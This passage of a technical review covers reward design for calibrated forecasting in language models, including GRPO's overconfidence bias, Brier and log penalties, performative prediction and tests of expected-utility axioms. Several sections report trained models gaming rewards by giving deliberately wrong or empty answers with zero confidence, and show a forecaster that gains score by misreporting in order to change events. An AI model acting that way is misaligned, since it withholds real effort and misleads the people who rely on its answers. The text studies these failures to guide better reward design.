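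*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. Under any strictly proper rule, the higher report scores better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. If the event has probability $p$, the higher report's average advantage is therefore $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, whatever the two reports are.

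For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec give an approximation. Let $\sigma_1$ be the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the answer is "yes", $\sigma_0$ the same for "no", and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the model's average rewards in the two cases. GRPO's expected estimate of the advantage of a report $r$ is then roughly

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\big[S_1(r)-\mu_1\big]+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\big[S_0(r)-\mu_0\big].$$

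The true advantage is the same expression without $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. The approximation assumes a large group and ignores the dependence between a group's average and its standard deviation. It also leaves out a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The paper's appendix mistakenly prints $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ with a plus sign in two places, but this doesn't affect the comparison between reports, because neither average depends on $r$.

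To see what the weights do, Bereket and Leskovec simulated GRPO's estimates for an event with a 70% chance, using groups of 1,000 reports from three different distributions. When the reports were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimates were close to the true advantages. GRPO overrated reports that were too high when the group was concentrated around 0.7, and overrated them even more when it was concentrated near 1. With the Brier score and the same three distributions, the approximation gives the highest estimated advantage to reports of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.98, respectively. Training that starts from widely scattered reports can therefore approach the honest report of 0.7 and then move past it.

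### The drift under any smooth proper rule

Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern for the log and Brier scores. They expected it to hold for strictly proper rules in general but did not prove it. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, covers every smooth proper rule when the model's reports are close together.

Suppose the reports cluster around a value $m$ with a small standard deviation $s$. Over such a narrow range each score is nearly a straight line, so the standard deviation of the rewards is $s$ times the steepness of the line. The derivative form of properness gives the slopes as $(1-m)h(m)$ and $-m\,h(m)$, and so

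$$\sigma_1=(1-m)\,h(m)\,s,\qquad \sigma_0=m\,h(m)\,s.$$

The slope of GRPO's estimated advantage at $m$ is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-m)h(m)}{\sigma_1}-\frac{(1-p)\,m\,h(m)}{\sigma_0}=\frac{p-(1-p)}{s}=\frac{2p-1}{s}.$$

Without the division, the slope would be $(p-m)h(m)$, which is zero when the reports are honest. With the division, $m$ and $h$ cancel. If the event has a 70% chance, training therefore pushes the reports upwards at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, with equal strength for a given spread. The push is zero only when the chance is exactly one half. Otherwise, the reports move towards 0 or 1, whichever corresponds to the likelier outcome, as they did in the synthetic experiment.

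The result agrees with measurements in the paper's appendix, where $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$ as the reports concentrate above one half. The formulas give a ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ of $m/(1-m)$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $m$ is above one half. Bereket and Leskovec based their expectation on the scores being concave, meaning that their graphs bend downwards. The calculation doesn't need concavity, so it also covers the spherical score, a well-known proper rule that isn't concave everywhere. It doesn't need large groups either, which matters for the CRISPR experiment because it used groups of only four. When a score is nearly a straight line, dividing by the standard deviation turns each advantage into the report's signed distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations, with the sign reversed for "no". Each "yes" then raises the reports as much as each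 "no" lowers them, so the reports move towards the more frequent answer.

The drift ends when the reports reach the end of the scale or become identical, because a group without differences in reward produces no update. It can also weaken earlier, if the standard deviation of the rewards becomes much smaller than the constant added to it. Until then, GRPO can lower the average reward that training is supposed to raise. If the answer is "yes" for 60% of the questions in a category, honest reports earn an average log score of −0.67, and reports of 0.99 earn −1.85.

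### Weights that belong to the algorithm

Like a forecaster who weights probabilities unevenly, GRPO's update averages the scores for the two outcomes with weights other than $p$ and $1-p$, and those weights determine the target report. When reports are closely clustered, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. If an event has a 70% chance and the model reports 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the model reports 0.84, the target is about 0.93.

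With the Tversky–Kahneman function, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.53 under the Brier score and stays there. GRPO's target instead moves, because its weights depend on the current reports, and no report strictly between 0 and 1 matches its own weight unless $p$ is one half. The final reports reveal at most the likelier outcome, as do reports under the fixed payments that work for every degree of risk aversion. Recalibration could replace 0.99 with 0.75 and bring the synthetic model's calibration error close to zero, but it couldn't separate a category with a rate of 0.55 from one with a rate of 0.95.

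The weights also don't show that a GRPO-trained model is risk-seeking when it reports 0.99. A table of 20 categories has no attitude to risk, and it became as overconfident as the theory predicts. The training arithmetic can produce such reports by itself, and these experiments didn't test how the model chooses among gambles.

### Why mathematics didn't expose the fault

Developers first used GRPO mainly on problems with definite answers. Every group of answers to a given mathematics problem is graded against the same correct answer, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much the problem counts in training but not which answer is best. In forecasting, some questions that look alike to the model resolve "yes" and others "no", and GRPO divides the rewards in the "yes" groups and the "no" groups by different standard deviations.

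Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had already proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation, for a different reason. When nearly all answers to a problem are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the problem gets extra weight, which they called a difficulty bias. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), also stops dividing by the length of the answer, because that division favoured long wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise identifies the division by the standard deviation, not the choice of baseline, as the step that changes the objective.

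The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO can be hard to detect from results on mathematics. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of school mathematics problems after ordinary GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% after two runs of Dr. GRPO. The improvement was no larger than the difference between runs.

### The same fault in forecasts of real events

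Three months before Bereket and Leskovec's paper, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reported the same problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. The model gave a probability of zero to events that it described as very unlikely, so at least some of its extreme forecasts were overconfident. Turtel and colleagues explained that the division shrinks the large penalties for rare confident mistakes, as it does for the report of 0.9 in the two-report example.

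The largest test so far, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers questions with more than two possible answers. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search an archive of dated news and then give a probability for each possible outcome of an event. They proved that in large groups, the division leads the model towards probabilities proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$, where $q_k$ is the correct probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ occurs. With several outcomes, this makes the forecast overconfident if the likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but otherwise it can flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

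In practice, the reported probabilities became too extreme. The table gives average scores on 3,188 forecasts. Its Brier scores sum the squared errors over all outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Reward in training | Brier, with division | Brier, without | Log score, with division | Log score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

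Before any training, the model's Brier score was 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. The second row is the cleaner comparison because the two models gave similar numbers of unusable answers, 10 with the division and 13 without. In the first row the numbers were 121 and 3, and giving each unusable answer the worst possible score accounts for about half of the gap in Brier score. When Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts, removing the division still improved both scores significantly. The models picked the right outcome about equally often, with no statistically significant difference under either reward.

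### Dropping the division

Leaving out the division, or using RLOO or PPO, fixes the problem. Leaving it out has some drawbacks, because the division keeps updates at a similar size when rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) proved that the division speeds up convergence under mild conditions, although in its experiments with 7-billion-parameter models the versions with and without it were statistically indistinguishable. Turtel and colleagues found that their model trained without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Adding penalties for such text reduced the problem without bringing back most of the extreme forecasts.

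Practice has partly changed. DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, defines the advantage in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, still presents the standard formula with the division. Users can switch the division off, and the documentation cites the difficulty bias as a reason to do so. It also describes a compromise that subtracts the group's average but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch of prompts. For a proper score, this should remove most of the distortion, because "yes" and "no" groups in a large batch then share the same divisor.

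Removing the division restores the incentive for honesty, but training can still fail for other reasons. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding forecasts by the actual results made calibration worse. They attribute this to the noise in single results and to updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced each result with the share of past games won by teams in a similar position, and excluded the reasoning text from the updates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as well calibrated as the betting market. Such a reward should also avoid GRPO's fault if it scores each forecast by its distance from a fixed win rate. Every group for a given position then has the same target, so the division can't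 change which report is best.

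## Rewarding stated confidence when the model's output affects the outcome

A forecaster can satisfy every expected-utility axiom, value its score linearly and still do better by misleading people. The proof that honest reporting maximizes the expected score assumes that the forecaster can't affect the chance of the event. But a model that answers a question and then rates its own answer can lower the chance of being right by choosing a worse answer. A public forecast of a bank run can also change the chance of a run, since depositors who read it may withdraw their money.

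### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model does better by guessing. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to report its real probability of being right.

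Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns $1-0.04=0.96$, and a wrong one earns $-0.64$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Whatever answer the model gives, the best confidence to state is $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. Damani and colleagues prove that both choices are optimal.

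The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly states its probability $p$ of being right scores $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.21 for an answer with a 30% chance. If it instead writes an answer that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence, it scores 0, which is better than the average score for any answer it doubts. Its stated confidence is still honest, but it is no longer trying to answer the question.

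### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. After answering, the model analysed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence.

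| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The six other tests used the models trained on HotpotQA. The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and greatly improved calibration. The model trained only for correctness had the same calibration error as a model that always reports full confidence and is right 63% of the time. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

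The improvement came mostly from the reward, not the extra analysis. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model that was also rewarded for its stated confidence to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

Calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar tasks. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1. The gain also varied between models. Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.23 on HotpotQA when trained with the combined reward, compared with 0.36 when trained with the correctness reward alone.

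### How heavy the penalty can be

Suppose an engineer who cares a lot about calibration multiplies the Brier penalty by $k$. An honest model then earns

$$p-k\,p(1-p),$$

and the slope of this in $p$ is $1-k+2kp$. If $k$ is at most 1, the slope is never negative, so a better answer never earns less. If $k$ is larger, the slope is negative for small $p$, and the whole expression is negative whenever $p$ is below $1-1/k$. At $k=2$, the model does better to give a wrong answer on purpose than to try any question on which its chance is below 50%.

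The log loss is unsafe at any weight. With log loss multiplied by $k$, an honest model's expected reward is $p+k[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)]$, which has slope $1+k\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The logarithm falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so for any positive $k$ the slope is negative when $p is small enough. At $k=1$, a deliberate mistake has a higher expected reward than any attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. At $k=0.1$, this is true only of attempts with less than about one chance in 8,000, so the problem hardly matters in practice.

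*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Tan, Lin and colleagues, gives a general test. Let a right answer with confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. If the rule is proper, an honest model's expected reward changes with the probability $p$ that its answer is right at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. The reward is therefore safe if a right answer never earns less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls with confidence and $g$ never rises, it is enough to check this at zero confidence. With a doubled Brier penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails. Without the doubling, both earn 0, so $k=1$ is the largest safe weight on the penalty.

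The test also shows how to fix the log loss. Tan and colleagues converted stated confidences so that the lowest possible value was 1/202. With $k=1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at every confidence the model can state.

### Where deliberate wrong answers appeared

Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier penalty alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and calibration error were both perfect.

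They also tested the reward that combines correctness with log loss on an artificial task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. It learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier penalty instead, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. However, the prompt had told the model that it could give the invalid answer with zero confidence if it was unsure, so it didn't have to discover this strategy itself. On HotpotQA, the model trained with log loss reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of deliberate mistakes.

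Tan and colleagues found them on ordinary questions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on several datasets, including HotpotQA with two sources removed at random from each question. A question becomes harder if a removed source was relevant. The table shows accuracy on some of these datasets after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Missing sources, easy | Missing sources, medium | Missing sources, hard |
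|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus Brier penalty | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Minus twice the Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus 0.19 times log loss | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

On the questions with missing sources, doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. We would expect this if the model gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The two safe rewards that include a penalty, in the second and last rows, caused no such drop.

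The model may not learn what the reward favours in theory. On the hard BigMath problems, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, although average accuracy was only about 32%. The model may have been nearly sure to solve some problems and hopeless at the rest, with few in between, or training may not have found the shortcut of giving up. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even though the model could get 53% of the easy problems right. It must therefore have had a better-than-even chance on some of them, and honest attempts at those would have earned more than giving up. A likely reason for the collapse is that a model that always gives up produces no real attempts for training to reward.

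A model can also give a wrong answer after good reasoning without doing so deliberately. One of Damani and colleagues' mathematics models, which had some supervised training before the combined reward, did badly in other subjects. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to put in arbitrary numbers raised its accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%. Since the reward gave the model no incentive to make deliberate mistakes, a formatting habit learned from mathematics is a better explanation.

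### Which mistakes cost more

Strictly proper rewards differ in how much they penalize overstated and understated confidence, which matters when a model can't estimate its own chances exactly. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the Brier penalty lowers the expected reward by 0.04 whether the model states 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7. Tan and colleagues tested another reward, which gives $c$ for a right answer stated with confidence $c$ and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. With this reward, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05.

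The difference comes from the weight $h$ that a proper rule gives to each decision threshold. For this reward, $h(c)=1/(1-c)$. This weight is largest near certainty, so overstating confidence crosses more heavily weighted thresholds than understating it. Rewards with more weight at low thresholds penalize understatement more than overstatement. Tan and colleagues arranged eight safe rewards on a spectrum, with correctness alone at the overconfident end, the combined Brier reward further along, and the reward with $h(c)=1/(1-c)$ at the underconfident end.

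The trained models broadly followed this order, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers affected the measured accuracy. An engineer could use the spectrum to choose which errors to tolerate, for instance by penalizing overconfidence more heavily in a medical system.

But a reward can be safe in theory and still hurt accuracy. On the easy DeepMath problems, the 3-billion-parameter model got 33.1% right with the reward at the underconfident end, compared with 51.1% with the combined Brier reward. This may be because the underconfident reward gives a weaker incentive to answer well. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, reported with honest confidence, earns 0.09 on average under that reward and 0.16 under the combined one.

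### Scoring only the confidence

A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the answer before training the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a question and an answer it has already produced, and trains only the confidence that follows. The reward is the log score of that confidence, with the confidence kept away from 0 and 1. If the same score also trained the answer, the model could gain by making deliberate mistakes. With the answer fixed, the model can't change its chance of being right, so the usual guarantee of a proper scoring rule applies.

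The drawback is that this training does not improve the answers. Damani and colleagues tried a version of it on a model already trained for correctness, using the Brier penalty to train only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.37 from training for correctness alone and 0.03 from training the answer and the confidence together. Damani and colleagues suggest that the earlier training may have made the model a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

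Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, used the log reward in a system that diagnoses abdominal diseases. One part proposes a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 10, and another uses them to decide whether to order more tests. The confidence can't affect whether the current proposal counts as correct, because the reward compares that proposal with the patient's recorded diagnosis. The system also trains on the correct diagnoses in separate rounds, which discourages deliberately wrong proposals. It uses GRPO instead of the PPO algorithm in Stangel and colleagues' method, so it could become overconfident if it keeps GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

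### Several answers with a confidence each

A doctor who gets a single answer with a confidence of 0.4 learns little about the other 60%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier penalties. Averaging gives each answer a penalty weight of one third, well below the limit of 1, so the model can't raise its expected reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

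The table compares this model with one that was trained to give a single answer and sampled three times. Both models were trained with a Brier penalty. The task in DDXPlus is to give possible diagnoses, the task in MBPP is to write short programs, and every question in this version of HotpotQA is missing at least one relevant paragraph.

| Test and model | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer |
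|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, single | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, single | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| MBPP, single | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| MBPP, three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The model trained to give three answers found more right answers on every test. On DDXPlus, its top answer was less accurate, perhaps because the reward is the same for a right answer in any position, so training doesn't favor putting the best one first.

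Calibration got worse on HotpotQA because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. Fewer than 30% of its answer sets contained the right answer, so calibrated confidences would usually have had a much lower total. Lower totals would have earned more reward, but training can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. Puri and colleagues found that exploration during training didn't correct this tendency.

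### Forecasts that change the event

When a model rates its own answer, the stated confidence doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so the confidence can stay honest even when the answer gets worse. If the forecast itself influences the event, the model can also stop reporting its real probability.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecaster's probability $q$ of a petrol shortage, and drivers who read it fill their tanks. If the resulting chance of a shortage is $0.1+0.7q$, the forecaster's belief depends on its report. An honest report must equal the chance it produces, so $q=0.1+0.7q$, which gives $q=1/3$. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a report a *fixed point*.

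| Report | Resulting chance of a shortage | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The Brier score favours a report of 0, which is false but keeps the chance of a shortage at 0.1. The error in that report adds 0.01 to the penalty, but the penalty from uncertainty about the event is only 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the honest report. Even a report of 1 gets a lower total penalty than the honest one.

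Drivers benefit from the false forecast in this example, but only by luck, since the score rewards predictability whether the outcome is good or bad. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank where a forecast $q$ makes the chance of a run

$$q-\tfrac32(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

The honest reports are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but the best report under the Brier score is 1. Reporting 1 makes the chance of a run about 95% and has an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest report of 0.1. A forecaster that maximises its score would therefore report that a bank run is certain, and would very probably cause one.

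### How far the report moves

For any smooth proper rule, let $f(q)$ be the chance that results from a report of $q$. The expected score is $G(q)+G'(q)[f(q)-q]$, where $G$ is the score an honest forecaster expects when the chance is fixed. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is zero, which gives

$$q-f(q)=\frac{f'(q)\,G'(q)}{h(q)}.$$

The factor $f'$ is the influence of the forecast on the event. $G'$ is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't, so it measures the forecaster's stake in the event. The scoring rule creates this stake, whereas a geologist with shares in an oil well has one from outside the contract. The weight $h$ in the denominator penalizes misreporting. An honest report can be best only if a small change in the report wouldn't affect the event, or if the report earns the same score whether or not the event happens.

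Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some pattern of influence under which it is the only honest report but another report scores better. This holds even if the event's probability always changes by less than the forecast does. They also show that such cases are typical. For a pattern of influence drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that a best report between 0 and 1 is honest is zero.

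The formula also bounds the gap between the report and the resulting chance. Under the Brier score, $G'/h$ is at most one half in absolute value, so the gap is at most half the maximum influence. Under the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the maximum influence. If the influence in the petrol example were 0.2 instead of 0.7, with the honest report still at 1/3, the best Brier report would be 0.28 and the resulting chance 0.32. In simulations with the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points, but their simple setting doesn't show how much influence real forecasts have.

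### Proposed remedies

For a yes-or-no event with limited influence, the payer can choose a rule that makes $G'/h$ as small as they like. With $G(q)=e^{Kq}/K$, the ratio is $1/K$ for every report. In the petrol example, $K=14$ brings the report within 0.05 of the resulting chance. The best report is 0.50 and the resulting chance is 0.45, so the report still pushes the chance well above the 1/3 that an honest report would produce. This rule also weights errors near 1 about a million times as heavily as errors near 0, which would make it hard to use for paying people or training models. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no choice of rule can make their limit on the error arbitrarily small.

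Other proposals change what the forecaster reports or how the payer checks it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster couldn't influence the event, and uses conditional forecasts. For example, a newspaper could forecast the chance of a shortage for each possible number of drivers who fill up. If the forecast affects shortages only through that number, those chances don't depend on the report. But the forecaster might still gain by steering drivers towards a number for which shortages are easy to predict.

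*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. Suppose two newspapers each receive their own Brier score minus the other's, and drivers respond to the average of the two forecasts. If both report 1/3, both receive zero whether or not there is a shortage, so making the event more predictable no longer helps. If only one moves its report away from 1/3, it loses on average. This assumes that both know equally well how drivers will react. A better-informed newspaper could still gain from outcomes that its rival predicts badly.

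A designer can also train the forecaster without crediting it for changing the event. The designer collects outcomes under the current forecast, fits the next forecast to their frequency and repeats. In the petrol example, a forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.66, then 0.56, then 0.49, and eventually settles at 1/3. Each round treats the outcomes as given, as ordinary training on log loss does. Reinforcement learning on live forecasts, by contrast, rewards a report for the score it earns by affecting events. The model cannot influence the outcomes of questions that were resolved before training, like the Polymarket questions that Turtel and colleagues used.

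Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated fitting and several other procedures, including prediction markets, lead to forecasts at or near fixed points. But an honest forecast can still do harm. In the bank example, repeated fitting ends at 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above, so a high first forecast can lead to an accurate forecast of a run that would otherwise have been unlikely.

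## Whether language models' choices obey the expected-utility axioms

A model's attitude to risk matters when a prompt describes a scoring rule and the model chooses its report by comparing the possible payments. It doesn't change which report scores highest on average when training maximises the average score. Researchers have tested models on most of the expected-utility axioms, nearly always with hypothetical money. On simple gambles, models that reason before answering usually pick the option with the higher expected value. No published study appears to test the reduction axiom directly, although scoring rules that reward a report with a chance of winning a prize, instead of a payment, depend on it.

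### Completeness and transitivity

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two they preferred. A model could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments it answered each question ten times, and the options also appeared in the opposite order. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

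Larger models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.

Completeness is harder to judge, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever option it labels. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, which improved their predictions of the models' other choices. *Sparks of Rationality*, which tests completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, counts it as a violation of completeness. This is reasonable because its prompts also allow the answer "Indifferent". Across model families and sizes, the models it tested obeyed the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering.

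### Independence

To put numbers on the preferences, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They chose the means and variances that best fitted the answers. They then had the models compare gambles, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and fitted a utility to each gamble in the same way. For an expected-utility maximiser, this number should equal the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities.

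The average gap between a gamble's utility and the expected utility of its outcomes shrank as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. This was also true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, where the correlation between the gap and the MMLU score was −0.68. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates.

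If the gap were zero for every gamble, the independence axiom would follow. A small average gap is weaker evidence, because choices that violate the axiom can also produce small gaps. For example, the Tversky–Kahneman weighting function produces the Allais pattern, but it puts the value of a 50–50 gamble 42% of the way from the worse outcome to the better one, close to the 50% that expected utility requires. For a 34% chance of the better outcome, there is almost no gap. A large gap wouldn't prove a violation either, because the fitted utilities measure how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, which may differ from how much risk the model would take to get the outcome it prefers.

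A more direct test uses a simpler version of the Allais gambles. The model chooses between a sure 3,000 dollars and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, as *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) sets out. Many people choose the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000, which violates independence.

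Language models sample their answers, and this randomness can produce the Allais pattern by chance. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) warns that tests using such paired choices are biased against expected utility when choices are random. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser picks the sure 3,000 in 90% of attempts, and its log odds are proportional to the difference in expected utility. Mixing in the 75% chance of nothing cuts that difference to a quarter, so it picks the 25% chance of 3,000 only 63% of the time. Its answers will show the Allais pattern in 33% of attempts and the opposite pattern in 6%, even though its preferences satisfy independence. A better test would have the model value each gamble separately, or check whether its more frequent choice changes between the two pairs.

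*Sparks of Rationality* scores independence as the share of cases that comply, which doesn't distinguish a systematic Allais pattern from scattered mistakes.

### Irrelevant alternatives and portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, test the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a different condition from the independence axiom despite the similar name. It requires that adding a clearly inferior third option to a menu leave the odds of choosing A over B unchanged. The independence axiom is about mixing the same gamble into both options, so a chooser with a fixed ranking can violate it by showing the Allais pattern and still ignore every inferior option on the menu.

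Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation. They answered with a single token and no reasoning. In the table, an irrelevant-alternatives index of 1 means the odds didn't change, 0.5 means they changed threefold, and Gemma 4's 0.122 means they changed about fifteenfold. The last column, $\beta$, measures risk aversion.

| Model | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | $\beta$ |
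|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
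| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on which options were offered. This dependence rarely changes a choice unless the two main options are nearly tied.

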